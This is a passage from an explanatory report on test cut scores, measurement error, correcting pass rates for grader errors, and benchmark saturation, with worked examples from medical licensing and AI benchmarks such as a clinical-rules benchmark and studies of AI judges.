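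Certification has no later stage to catch the mistakes. A licensed pilot flies passengers, and Zieky and Perie use pilot licensing as an example where passing someone who deserves to fail is clearly worse than failing someone who deserves to pass. Similarly, *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that a positive result on even a highly sensitive medical screening test does not by itself establish that a patient has the condition. Sensitivity, the medical name for s, is calculated only from people who have the condition, so it does not reflect how many healthy people also test positive.

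The choice of cut score depends on the relative harm of the two errors. Moving from the lenient to the stricter cut score reduces false passes from 80 to 10 and raises false fails from 1 to 20. With 70 fewer false passes and 19 more false fails, the lenient cut score is better only if a false fail does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a false pass. That could be true of a first-year university test that students can't retake, but it seems unlikely for a pilot's licence. Zieky and Perie add that if false passes caused no harm, it would be best to pass everyone.

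Even failing the lenient test doesn't prove that a candidate is incompetent. Medical students learn that a negative result on a sensitive test rules out the disease, but *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* argues that this holds only when the disease is fairly rare. Similarly, failing a lenient test rules out competence only when competence is fairly rare. In a field where 90% of candidates are competent, a candidate who fails the lenient test has a 31% chance of being competent, so a board should probably offer a second attempt. With the stricter test, two-thirds of those who fail in such a field are competent.

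A board also can't easily make up for a lenient test by repeating it. If the results were independent, a candidate would have to pass ten such tests before the combined likelihood ratio exceeded the 8 that a single strict pass provides. In practice the results wouldn't be independent, because someone who passes when the questions cover only basic material will probably pass the next test of the same kind. The combined ratio for ten passes would therefore be lower.

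### From one pass to a pass rate

A pass rate combines the passes of competent and incompetent candidates. If π is the competent share of the field, the candidate pass rate R is

R = πs + (1 − π)f

The first term counts the competent candidates who pass and the second counts the incompetent ones. Rearranging gives R = f + π(s − f), and therefore

π = (R − f) / (s − f)

Suppose that 95% of candidates pass and that s is 0.99. If f is 0.80, the competent share is 0.15 / 0.19, or 79%. If f is 0.90, the share is 0.05 / 0.09, or 56%. The table shows how this share varies with s and f at the same pass rate.

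| Share of incompetent candidates who pass (f) | Competent share if s = 0.97 | Competent share if s = 0.99 | Competent share if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| 0.50 | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| 0.80 | 88% | 79% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 71% | 56% | 50% |
| 0.94 | 33% | 20% | 17% |

With s at 0.99, a 95% pass rate is compatible with any share of competent candidates from zero (if f is 0.95) to 96% (if no incompetent candidate passes). A rough estimate of f is enough to get that share roughly right when f is low, but the same imprecision makes the pass rate almost useless when f is high.

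Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gives a correction. The correction is the formula above, with 1 − f written as specificity, the chance that a healthy person tests negative.

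Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the estimator to a rapid HIV test that 225 pregnant participants took in an East African survey. Twelve of them (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections (s = 94.1%) and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people (f = 3.1%). Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%.

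However, the standard error of that estimate is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. Much of this uncertainty arises because f was estimated from 32 people. If the validation study had found no false positives, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%. If it had found two, the formula would have given a negative prevalence. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result means the assumed values of s and f couldn't have produced the observed rate. An examiner can use the same check. If 95% of a field passed, an estimate that 97% of incompetent candidates pass must be wrong for that field.

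Estimates also become less stable as s and f get closer together. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the variance of the corrected figure grows with 1 / (s − f)². In the examples above, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate shifts the estimated competent share by 1.4 points for the stricter test, 5.3 points for the lenient one, and 11 points for a test with f at 0.90. If s and f are equal, the test cannot distinguish the two groups, and the formula divides by zero.

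### The same correction for AI graders

The formula also applies to item pass rates when a language model marks the answers. Here π is the share of answers that are correct, and f is the chance that the grader accepts a wrong one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a grader that accepts every answer gives a 100% pass rate whatever the true accuracy.

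They also consider a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. It reports a pass rate of 60% for a system that is right half the time and 87% for one that is right 95% of the time. The two errors cancel out at a true accuracy of 75%, so the reported rate is too high for systems below that level and too low for those above it. A high reported rate is therefore not always inflated.

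To correct the rate, people have to mark a sample of answers that the model has also marked, including enough wrong answers to estimate f. For the grader in this example, with a reported rate of 30% and a very large test, Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 human-marked answers would make the 95% confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points.

How much the correction matters depends on how close the reported rate is to f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers had made the same criticism, and estimated s at 87.1% and f at 3.2%. Where the raw rate of matching criticisms was about 20%, the correction changed it by less than one point. A raw rate of 5% would fall to about 2%. When pass rates are high, f may be high too, so even a rate of 95% could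 be close to it.

The correction can mislead when the grader's error rates differ between systems. Suppose systems A and B each answer half the questions correctly, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct answers from both. It accepts 20% of A's wrong answers but 40% of B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. The raw rates are 55% and 65%. An analyst who corrects both with the average f of 0.30 gets 42% and 58%, which widens the gap from 10 points to 17 even though the systems are equally accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* identifies this problem with shared calibration, and the remedy is to estimate f separately for each system.

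### When the field really is strong

A well-selected or well-trained group of candidates should have a high pass rate. If 95% of candidates are competent, a sound test with s at 0.99 and f at 0.10 will pass about 95% of all candidates. Raising the cut score just to make the failure rate more impressive could do real harm. Among 1,000 such candidates, the stricter cut score from the first example would fail 235, of whom 190 would be competent.

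A high pass rate isn't evidence that the test is lenient, but it doesn't show that the field is strong either. A 95% rate is just as likely from a field that is 96% competent with f at 0.10 as from one that is 56% competent with f at 0.90. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the pass rate gives a reader no reason to favor either explanation.

When the field is strong, most people who pass a lenient test are competent, but this is almost entirely because of their selection and training. The test would still pass 40 of the 50 incompetent people in that field of 1,000. An employer would therefore have reason to check the selection and training instead of the test result.

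The most direct way to find f, the pass rate among people who lack the competence, is to give the test to people known to lack it. The panel judgments in the contrasting groups method can supply such a group, but suitable people are hard to find. Nearly all members of the public would fail a medical examination, but a board needs to know how often a poorly prepared medical graduate would pass. Edwards and colleagues note more generally that estimates of s and f have to carry over to the population being studied. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* also defines s and f for samples whose disease status is known with certainty, and no examination board can identify incompetent people with certainty.

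A weaker group's pass rate can still put an upper limit on f. In the USMLE figures for Step 2 CK given earlier, the pass rate was 98% for first-time US MD candidates and 64% for repeat candidates from schools outside the United States. Repeat candidates include both competent and incompetent people, so their pass rate should lie between f and s, which means f should be 64% or less. If f is 64% and s is between 98% and 100%, at least 94% of the first-time US MD candidates would be competent.

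This supports the boards' reply, but it assumes that incompetent first-time candidates are no more likely to pass than incompetent repeat candidates. That assumption may well be wrong. Repeat candidates have usually failed before, so the group excludes incompetent people who passed on their first attempt.

A harder test of the same competence would also distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the two fields with a 95% pass rate take a test with s at 0.80 and f at 0.10. About 77% of the strong field would pass, compared with 49% of the weak field. The examiners would need results from other candidates to know how competent people do on the harder test. Otherwise, a low pass rate might only mean that the test was too hard.

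The evidence that matters most to the public is how candidates perform later, and some exists for doctors. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links doctors' results in two British postgraduate examinations to sanctions against them. It also describes a 2014 American study of doctors who had trained abroad, in which Norcini and colleagues found that those with poorer USMLE results had higher mortality among their patients a decade later.

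*Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* cites a systematic review that found minimal correlation between Step 1 and Step 2 CK scores and measures such as supervisors' ratings, but also a Pennsylvania study in which higher scores on all three Steps went with lower mortality and shorter hospital stays. The paper argues that tying a patient's outcome to one doctor's score oversimplifies how hospitals work. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* offers some support for this argument. It attributed 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying to differences between physicians and 12% to differences between hospitals, so even a perfect measure of a doctor's competence could detect only a modest effect on mortality.

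The mortality findings are better evidence that the scores are meaningful than that the cut score is in the right place. Doctors who never pass don't get a licence, so nobody can compare their patients' outcomes with those of doctors who passed. But a board can compare outcomes for doctors who barely passed and doctors who passed comfortably. If patients of those who barely passed fare noticeably worse after allowing for differences between hospitals and patients, the cut score may be too low, even if the field as a whole was well trained.

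## Whether a result is clearly above or below the cut score

A candidate who passes by a point or two might have failed on another day or with different questions. Zieky and Perie point out that most tests can't distinguish well between people whose scores are very close, yet those just above and just below a cut score get opposite results. The more scores vary by chance, the less a reader can trust such a result.

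### The standard error of measurement

A person's true score is the average score they would get over many equivalent tests. It isn't necessarily a fair measure of what they know, because lenient marking, for example, raises everyone's true score. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, treat such systematic influences as threats to validity and use the term "measurement error" only for random variation around the true score.

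Reliability, as Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines it, is the extent to which scores are consistent across occasions, editions of the test, or raters. Its usual measure runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in true scores. The standard error of measurement converts it into points:

standard error of measurement = σ × √(1 − reliability)

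where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error is 10 × √0.16 = 4 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of a person's scores will be within eight points of the true score.

Suppose the cut score is 60 and a candidate's true score is 58. The candidate passes by scoring at least two points, or half a standard error, above the true score. That happens about 31% of the time. The table also shows the chance of passing if a board lowers the cut score by one standard error, as the Dubai medical school did, or allows three attempts with independent errors.

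| True score | Passes at a cut score of 60 | Passes at a cut score of 56 | Passes at 60 within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| 54 | 7% | 31% | 19% |
| 58 | 31% | 69% | 67% |
| 62 | 69% | 93% | 97% |
| 66 | 93% | 99% | over 99% |

Three attempts help a candidate at 58 about as much as the lower cut score does. A board that allows retakes is therefore more lenient than its cut score suggests, even if candidates learn nothing between attempts.

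The standard error also depends on the length of the test. *A Practical Comparison of Decision Consistency Estimates* (Wolkowitz and Smith, 2024) reports a standard error of 3.6 questions, or about 4.5% of the total, for an 80-question licensing exam, and 6.9 questions, or about 2%, for a 350-question one.

Reliability is harder to compare between groups because it depends on how much the candidates differ. If the standard deviation in the example fell from 10 to 5 while the standard error stayed at 4, reliability would fall from 0.84 to 0.36. The test would be just as precise for each person, but most of the differences between people's scores would be due to chance.

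Published standard errors can also be too small. Lee and Harris explain that coefficient alpha, a common estimate of reliability, is based on a single sitting and so leaves out day-to-day variation. They also note that the error usually differs between score levels, so one overall figure may be wrong for candidates near the cut score.

### How often candidates would get the same result again

Classification consistency is the proportion of candidates who would get the same result, pass or fail, on two equivalent tests. The main American professional standards for testing, which Wolkowitz and Smith quote, call for an estimate of this proportion whenever a test sorts people into categories. Nobody can retake a test without remembering the first attempt, so analysts usually estimate consistency from one set of scores.

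Classification accuracy is the proportion of candidates whose result matches the one their true score would give. Neither classification accuracy nor classification consistency shows whether the cut score is in the right place. An incompetent candidate with a true score of 75 will pass consistently at a cut score of 60, and the classification will count as accurate.

Lenient tests also look good when judged by consistency. If 95% of candidates pass each of two sittings and the results are unrelated, the chance of passing both is 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, and the chance of failing both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The two sittings agree 90.5% of the time, even though the results give no information about the candidates. Zieky and Perie's comparison of 50% agreement to flipping a coin holds only when half the candidates pass.

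Michael Subkoviak, a measurement researcher whom Wolkowitz and Smith cite, recommended a consistency above 0.85 for tests used in serious decisions. If a lottery decided who passed, consistency would reach that level once about 92% of candidates passed. Subkoviak warned that consistency tends to be higher when the numbers of passes and fails are very unequal.

Well-designed examinations have the opposite problem, because licensing boards often write many questions at the level of a borderline candidate. Wolkowitz and Smith point out that this can increase the number of scores near the cut score. On the 80-question examination, one method estimated a consistency of 0.76 for a cut score of 61, where scores were dense, and 0.95 for a cut score of 69, which few candidates reached. The questions and candidates were the same, so the higher figure is not evidence of a better test.

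### Correcting for chance agreement

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement expected by chance, Pe:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The following results show kappa for two cut scores in the earlier bell-curve example (mean 75, standard deviation 10, reliability 0.84).

| | Cut score of 75 | Cut score of 60 |
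|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50% | 93.3% |
| Same result on both sittings | 81.7% | 94.3% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87.5% |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Failing candidates who would pass a second sitting | 18% | 43% |

Lowering the cut score raises consistency but lowers kappa. The last row is more worrying for a board that relies on a lenient test to remove unsuitable people. Few candidates score far below 60, so many of those who fail have true scores near or above the cut score and are unlucky.

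Kappa has its own weakness when nearly everyone passes, because it can be modest even when agreement is high. In an example from Wolkowitz and Smith, 90 of 100 candidates pass both sittings, five fail both, and five get different results. The sittings agree for 95% of candidates, but chance alone would produce 86% agreement, so kappa is only 0.64. Wolkowitz and Smith call this a paradox and suggest that it is why licensing boards rarely use kappa.

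The modest kappa of 0.64 seems reasonable, since three of the eight candidates who failed the first sitting passed the second. Kappa's instability is a bigger problem. If the five people who failed both sittings had passed both, agreement would still be 95%, but kappa would fall to slightly below zero. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens call kappa "precarious" when one category dominates, because its standard error is typically large and its value mostly reflects the consistency of the larger category, or just that category's size. When the pass rate is high, the four underlying counts are more useful than either agreement or kappa.

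Accuracy figures also need careful interpretation. Lee and Harris repeat earlier researchers' warning that if 95% of a population has mastered a subject, passing everyone classifies 95% of people correctly but misclassifies every non-master.

### The interval around one system's score

An AI system's item pass rate also varies by chance, because the tasks on a benchmark are a sample of those it could have contained. An analyst can calculate this uncertainty from the number of tasks and the share the system passed, without measuring the differences among many candidates.

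The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, includes every true pass rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. For a 95% interval, a true rate p is included if

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p̂ is the observed pass rate and n the number of tasks. The square root is the standard error that the observed rate would have if p were the true rate. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

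(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a system passes 127 of 137 tasks, or 92.7%, the confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from 87.1% to 96.0%. A true rate of 95% is inside that interval because such a system would pass 130 tasks on average, with a standard error of 2.6 tasks, and 127 is only 1.2 standard errors below that average. If the true rate were 90%, the average would be 123 and the standard error 3.5, so 127 would be only 1.1 standard errors above the average.

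A simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 88.3% to 97.1%, but it works poorly near 100%. For a system that passed all 137 tasks, it would give an interval of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval would run from 97.3% to 100%.

### An undecided result on AusClinBench

The result of 127 out of 137 comes from *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026). Epstein wrote 142 questions about Australian medical rules, on subjects such as medicine subsidies, billing and vaccination, and gave them to 28 AI models between July and October 2026. He counted an answer as correct only if every part matched the key exactly, and he separately scored five questions that had no definite answer in the guidelines. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro had the highest score on the other 137 when the models had to answer without being shown the rule.

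Before running any model, Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote a stopping rule. Models fail if the leading model's whole interval is below the cut score and pass if it is all above. If the interval includes the cut score, the result is undecided and the benchmark needs more questions. The table shows the scores that lead to each outcome with 137 questions.

| Cut score | Models fail | Undecided | Models pass |
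|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 116 or fewer correct | 117 to 130 | 131 or more |
| 95% | 125 or fewer correct | 126 to 135 | 136 or 137 |

GPT-6 Astra Pro's score of 92.7%, from 127 correct answers, is not clearly above or below either cut score, 90% or 95%. Epstein calculates that if the model kept scoring 92.7%, the test would need about 350 questions for its interval to fall wholly below 95%. By the same formula, the test would need about 475 questions for the interval to fall wholly above 90%.

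#### A cut score changed after the results

The cut score in the original plan was 90%. Epstein raised it to 95% on 7 September 2026, when he already knew the results of an earlier version of the benchmark. He raised it because he thought an error rate of one in ten was too high for decisions about a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. He describes 95% as his own judgment, not an established standard.

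A model with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would fail about 3% of the time under the original cut score and about 73% under the new one. The higher failure rate is appropriate if patients need 95% accuracy, but someone who chooses the cut score after seeing the results can also determine the verdict, even unintentionally.

Epstein also had an interest in the outcome. The project would have continued if the verdict had been failure, and he runs a consultancy that could offer advice on clinical AI. He discloses both facts and reports the result at both cut scores. Neither cut score yields a verdict, so changing it did not create one. Zieky and Perie expect a board that changes a panel's cut score to adjust it before using it and to document the reasons. Epstein documented his reasons, but he had already applied the original cut score to ten models in July and concluded that leading models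 failed. He has since withdrawn that conclusion and says that a regulator using such a benchmark should set the cut score before seeing results.

#### One or two wrong answer keys

The Wilson interval assumes that every answer is marked correctly. Epstein wrote all the answer keys himself. An independent review by two other general practitioners is due but has not yet happened.

If one of the 127 GPT-6 Astra Pro answers marked correct had only matched an error in the answer key, the model's score would fall to 126 and the result would still be undecided. If two had, the interval would run from 85.3% to 94.9%, and the verdict would be that models fail.

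Such errors are plausible. One question asked how long an Aboriginal teenager should receive preventive treatment after an episode of acute rheumatic fever. Epstein based the key on a 2017 review, although the national guideline had changed in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer and were marked wrong, while eight gave the outdated answer and were marked right. Correcting the key raised GPT-6 Astra Pro's score from 126 to 127. It also increased the number of questions needed to show that the model falls below 95%, from about 205 to about 350.

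Agreement among models isn't a reliable way to find errors in the answer key. Most models were right about rheumatic fever, but on a billing question eight of nine agreed on an answer that contradicted the official source.

An independent review may be more likely to raise the leader's score than to lower it, because a model that answers by the current rule will usually not match a wrong key. But GPT-6 Astra Pro would need nine of its ten missed questions changed to correct to pass clearly at 95%, and it would fail with two fewer correct answers.

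#### Choosing the best of 28 scores

The interval also doesn't account for how Epstein chose the model. The highest of many scores is probably partly due to luck. If 28 models all had a true accuracy of 90% and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 95% on 137 questions.

The bias in AusClinBench is probably much smaller, because the models differ widely and only GPT-6 Astra, at 92.0%, came close to the leader. If two models were equally good and their errors were independent, the higher score would be too high by a little over one percentage point on average. Both models answered the same questions, so they shared some of their luck, which reduces the bias further. Testing the chosen model on new questions would remove the bias.

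Adding questions until the result is decided also makes a false verdict more likely. A 95% interval calculated once misses the true rate about 5% of the time. If a model's true accuracy is exactly at the cut score and an analyst checks after each of five equal batches of questions, the chance of at least one false verdict is about 14%. Epstein acknowledges that his rule has no maximum number of questions and doesn't correct for repeated checks.

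A second run on the same questions could also change whether GPT-6 Astra Pro passes. When Epstein ran one of the July models twice, 97.2% of the results agreed. The same rate of disagreement would affect about four of the 137 answers. Some changes would probably cancel out, but a net loss of two would be enough for GPT-6 Astra Pro to fail. Epstein repeated only that one run, so GPT-6 Astra Pro's own consistency is unknown.

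#### Which questions the score represents

The interval applies to questions like those in the benchmark, which may differ from the questions that arise in a clinic. Billing makes up 37% of AusClinBench. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 79.2% on the rules for prescribing subsidised medicines and between 92.3% and 100% in each of the other four areas. In a practice where half the questions concerned subsidised medicines and the rest were spread evenly over the other areas, the model's average score would be about 88%. Adding questions in the same proportions would narrow the interval but would not correct for this difference.

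#### Who has to prove what

Epstein proposes that regulators set a minimum accuracy for AI models used in clinical products. If the minimum were 95%, GPT-6 Astra Pro's result would be undecided. A regulator that required proof of at least 95% accuracy would reject the model, while one that excluded only models shown to be below 95% would accept it.

Requiring proof with only 137 questions would also exclude most good models. A model with a true accuracy of 97% would get the necessary 136 correct answers only about 8% of the time. If it scored exactly 97%, the test would need about 460 questions to show that its true accuracy was above 95%.

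## How scores become compressed and what is lost

Two candidates can both score well above the cut score and still be impossible to rank, and score compression makes this more likely.

### Four causes of compression

Scores bunch together when a test has too few hard items, when raters are lenient, when the scale has too few usable steps, or when the candidates really are similar. An average of 94% with little spread could come from any of these, but more detailed data can usually show the cause.

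| Cause | What the scores look like | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few hard items | Scores pile up at the top, often with many perfect scores | A harder test of the same skill spreads the candidates out |
| Lenient raters | Scores are higher than the scale's descriptions warrant | Stricter raters give the same work lower scores |
| Too few usable steps | Most scores take the same two or three values | Raters can rank pieces of work that they scored equally |
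| Similar candidates | Scores bunch anywhere on the scale | The same test separates a more varied group |

An easy item provides little information about strong candidates. Under the Rasch model described earlier, the information from an item is P(1 − P), where P is the candidate's chance of answering correctly. This equals 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.02 when P is 98%, so about 13 of the easier items provide as much information as one of the harder ones.

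In *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, Choi (2026) simulated a ceiling effect by giving the same test to increasingly strong groups. The share of perfect scores rose from 0.2% to 24.7%. Among the top fifth of candidates, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability fell from 0.545 to 0.276, and the number of distinct estimates fell from 369 to 43. A second statistical model did no better, because candidates who answer everything correctly produce identical data.

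Leniency alone raises scores without compressing them, at least until some reach the top of the scale. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark marked by AI judges, found that the judges differed in leniency by up to 1.10 logits (units of log-odds), enough to raise a 75% chance of success on an item to 90%. The researchers could subtract each judge's leniency once they had estimated it.

Some raters also compress scores directly, by marking weak work too high and strong work too low. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined AI judges of essays from ENEM, a Brazilian examination scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Chance errors in the human scores could explain part of this pattern, because some of the highest-scoring essays received their human scores partly by luck. Of four other sets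 of essays, two showed clear compression, one showed none and one showed the reverse.

Compressed scores can still rank candidates reasonably well. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), an AI judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.481 with the average of two human raters, while the two raters' correlation with each other was 0.483. This comparison favors the judge, because an average of two raters is less noisy than a single rater. A third human rater of the same quality would probably have a correlation of about 0.56 with that average.

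A ten-point scale may have only three or four usable steps if raters avoid both ends, as *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) says several studies have found AI raters do. To separate this problem from leniency, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) extends the Rasch model to ratings of text summaries on a five-point scale:

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here P(c) is the probability of a rating of c, θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is the severity of the dimension being rated, and τ_c is the difficulty of moving from c to c + 1. A lenient rater has a low ρ, which makes every step up the scale more likely. If both lenient and severe raters hesitate to move from 4 to 5, τ_4 will be high. The model can't detect leniency shared by every rater, because it estimates each rater's severity relative to the others. Detecting shared leniency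 requires summaries of known quality.

Candidates who get similar scores on a short test may still differ, because a short test can miss real differences. An equivalence test addresses this problem by checking whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), people rated AI systems' open-ended answers, and all 28 pairs among the eight highest-scoring systems were equivalent to within five points. The ratings also separated these systems from a weaker group by more than 1.8 standard deviations, so they could detect large differences. But the top systems could still differ in ways the rating scale had no room to record.

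### Ties, noise and weaker correlations

If eight applicants for five places all have perfect scores, the employer can't use the test to choose between them. The employer has to use something else, which may be less fair or less relevant than a harder test would have been.

When scores are close but not tied, chance often decides the order. Suppose one AI system has a true accuracy of 99% and another 98%, and both answer 200 questions. If their errors are independent, the weaker system will score higher about 15% of the time and tie about 12%. Published rankings rarely account for this. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

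Compression also weakens correlations with outside measures. Suppose test scores correlate 0.50 with later performance, and both follow bell curves. If an examiner reports only whether each candidate was in the top half, the correlation falls to 0.40. If the examiner reports only pass or fail and 95% pass, it falls to 0.24. Researchers who used those pass/fail results might conclude that the test hardly predicts performance, even though most of the drop in correlation came from the lenient cut score.

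When candidates are similar to one another, both reliability and correlations are lower, even when the full scores are available. A correlation of 0.50 among all applicants falls to about 0.28 in a selected group whose scores are half as spread out.

Percentages near 100% also make large differences look small. An improvement from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures. If a job has 50 independent steps that must all succeed, a system that succeeds at 98% of steps completes the job 36% of the time. At 99%, it completes the job 61% of the time. Moving from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds of success, as does moving from 50% to 67%.

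### The saturation index

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling and can't be told apart statistically. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes an index of saturation that runs from 0 to 1. The index requires only the number of questions (n), the highest score (s₁) and the fifth-highest score (s₅).

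The first step is to calculate an effective sample size:

n_eff = n^α, with α = 0.5 by default

The default replaces the number of questions with its square root. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues did not want the largest to get very low values simply because of their size.

The next step is the standard error of the gap between the first and fifth systems:

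SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff)

Dividing the gap by this standard error gives the normalised range, R, and the index, S, follows from R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the standard error, S approaches 0. Akhtar and colleagues call S very low below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high from 0.9 upwards.

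Suppose the leader scores 92% and the fifth system 90% on 1,000 questions. The effective sample size is √1,000, or 31.6. The standard error is √((0.0736 + 0.09) / 31.6) = 0.072, so R = 0.02 / 0.072 = 0.28 and S = exp(−0.077) = 0.93. The benchmark therefore has very high saturation.

With α at 1, the effective sample size is the full 1,000. The standard error falls to 0.0128, R rises to 1.56, and S is exp(−2.44), or 0.09, which is low. The scores and questions are the same in both calculations.

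The square root has no basis in ordinary sampling theory. A benchmark with many near-duplicate questions contains less information than its size suggests, but how much less depends on the questions. On a large benchmark, the default can treat clearly different systems as indistinguishable. For example, scores of 92% and 90.8% on 10,000 questions differ by three standard errors by the usual calculation, yet the index is 0.91.

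Even with the full sample size, the index classifies a gap of 1.56 standard errors as low saturation, although a gap that small is not significant at the 95% level. The "low" label can therefore apply to systems that the benchmark has failed to separate.

Akhtar and colleagues work through five real benchmarks. The last column below applies the same formulas with α at 1.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Default index | Index with full sample size |
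|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

They also tested how much their choices mattered across 60 benchmarks:

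| Change from the default | Rank correlation with the default index | Benchmarks that stayed in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Third system instead of fifth | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The rank correlations support using the index to compare benchmarks, but the categories are much less reliable. Raising α to 1 can only lower the index, so all 49 benchmarks that changed category moved towards less saturation. Akhtar and colleagues say that most changes across their tests were between neighbouring categories, but three of the five worked examples above move by two or three categories.

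### What the 60 benchmarks had in common

By the default index, 29 of the 60 text-based benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The count would be lower with α set to 1, so the finding that nearly half the benchmarks were this saturated depends partly on the default.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included other features. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their systems for a fixed test. Older benchmarks may also have easier questions because they were written when systems were weaker.

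Benchmark size was the other consistent predictor, with larger benchmarks less saturated. This is partly because the index itself depends on the number of questions. Scores of 92% and 90% give an index of 0.98 on 100 questions and 0.78 on 10,000, even though the gap between the scores is the same.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but the comparison is uncertain because the different kinds of benchmark also differed in age. The paper gives ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as one example of a benchmark that has lasted. That example has aged quickly, since *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists a score of 92.5% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2.

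Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference in saturation when test questions were kept private, and they reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if private benchmarks became saturated half as often as the whole set did, there would be about a one-in-four chance of finding two or more of the four saturated. The study shows that keeping questions private doesn't guarantee a benchmark a long useful life, but it included too few private benchmarks to rule out a benefit.

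### Does saturation mean the task is solved?

Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation can be good news. If a benchmark is valid and the leading systems all score near its ceiling, they may have mastered the task. A school that wants software to mark single-digit sums doesn't need its test to rank the five best products.

This reply is sound when the remaining errors are tolerable and the test covers the whole task, but a high score alone doesn't establish either condition. Wrong answer keys add to the doubt, as they did on AusClinBench. If 2% of the keys are wrong, a score of 98% doesn't show whether the system or the key was wrong on the other 2%. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up questions from 15 popular benchmarks and found that the leading systems of early 2025 still failed some elementary mathematics problems.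 Newer systems may no longer fail those problems, but their developers would need a clean test to know.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a low-effort way to look for flawed questions. Under the Rasch model, systems that answer one question correctly should be more likely to answer the others correctly, so a question that stronger systems tend to miss is suspect. The check requires results from weaker systems as well as leading ones, because if every system answers a question correctly, its correlation with the other questions can't be calculated.

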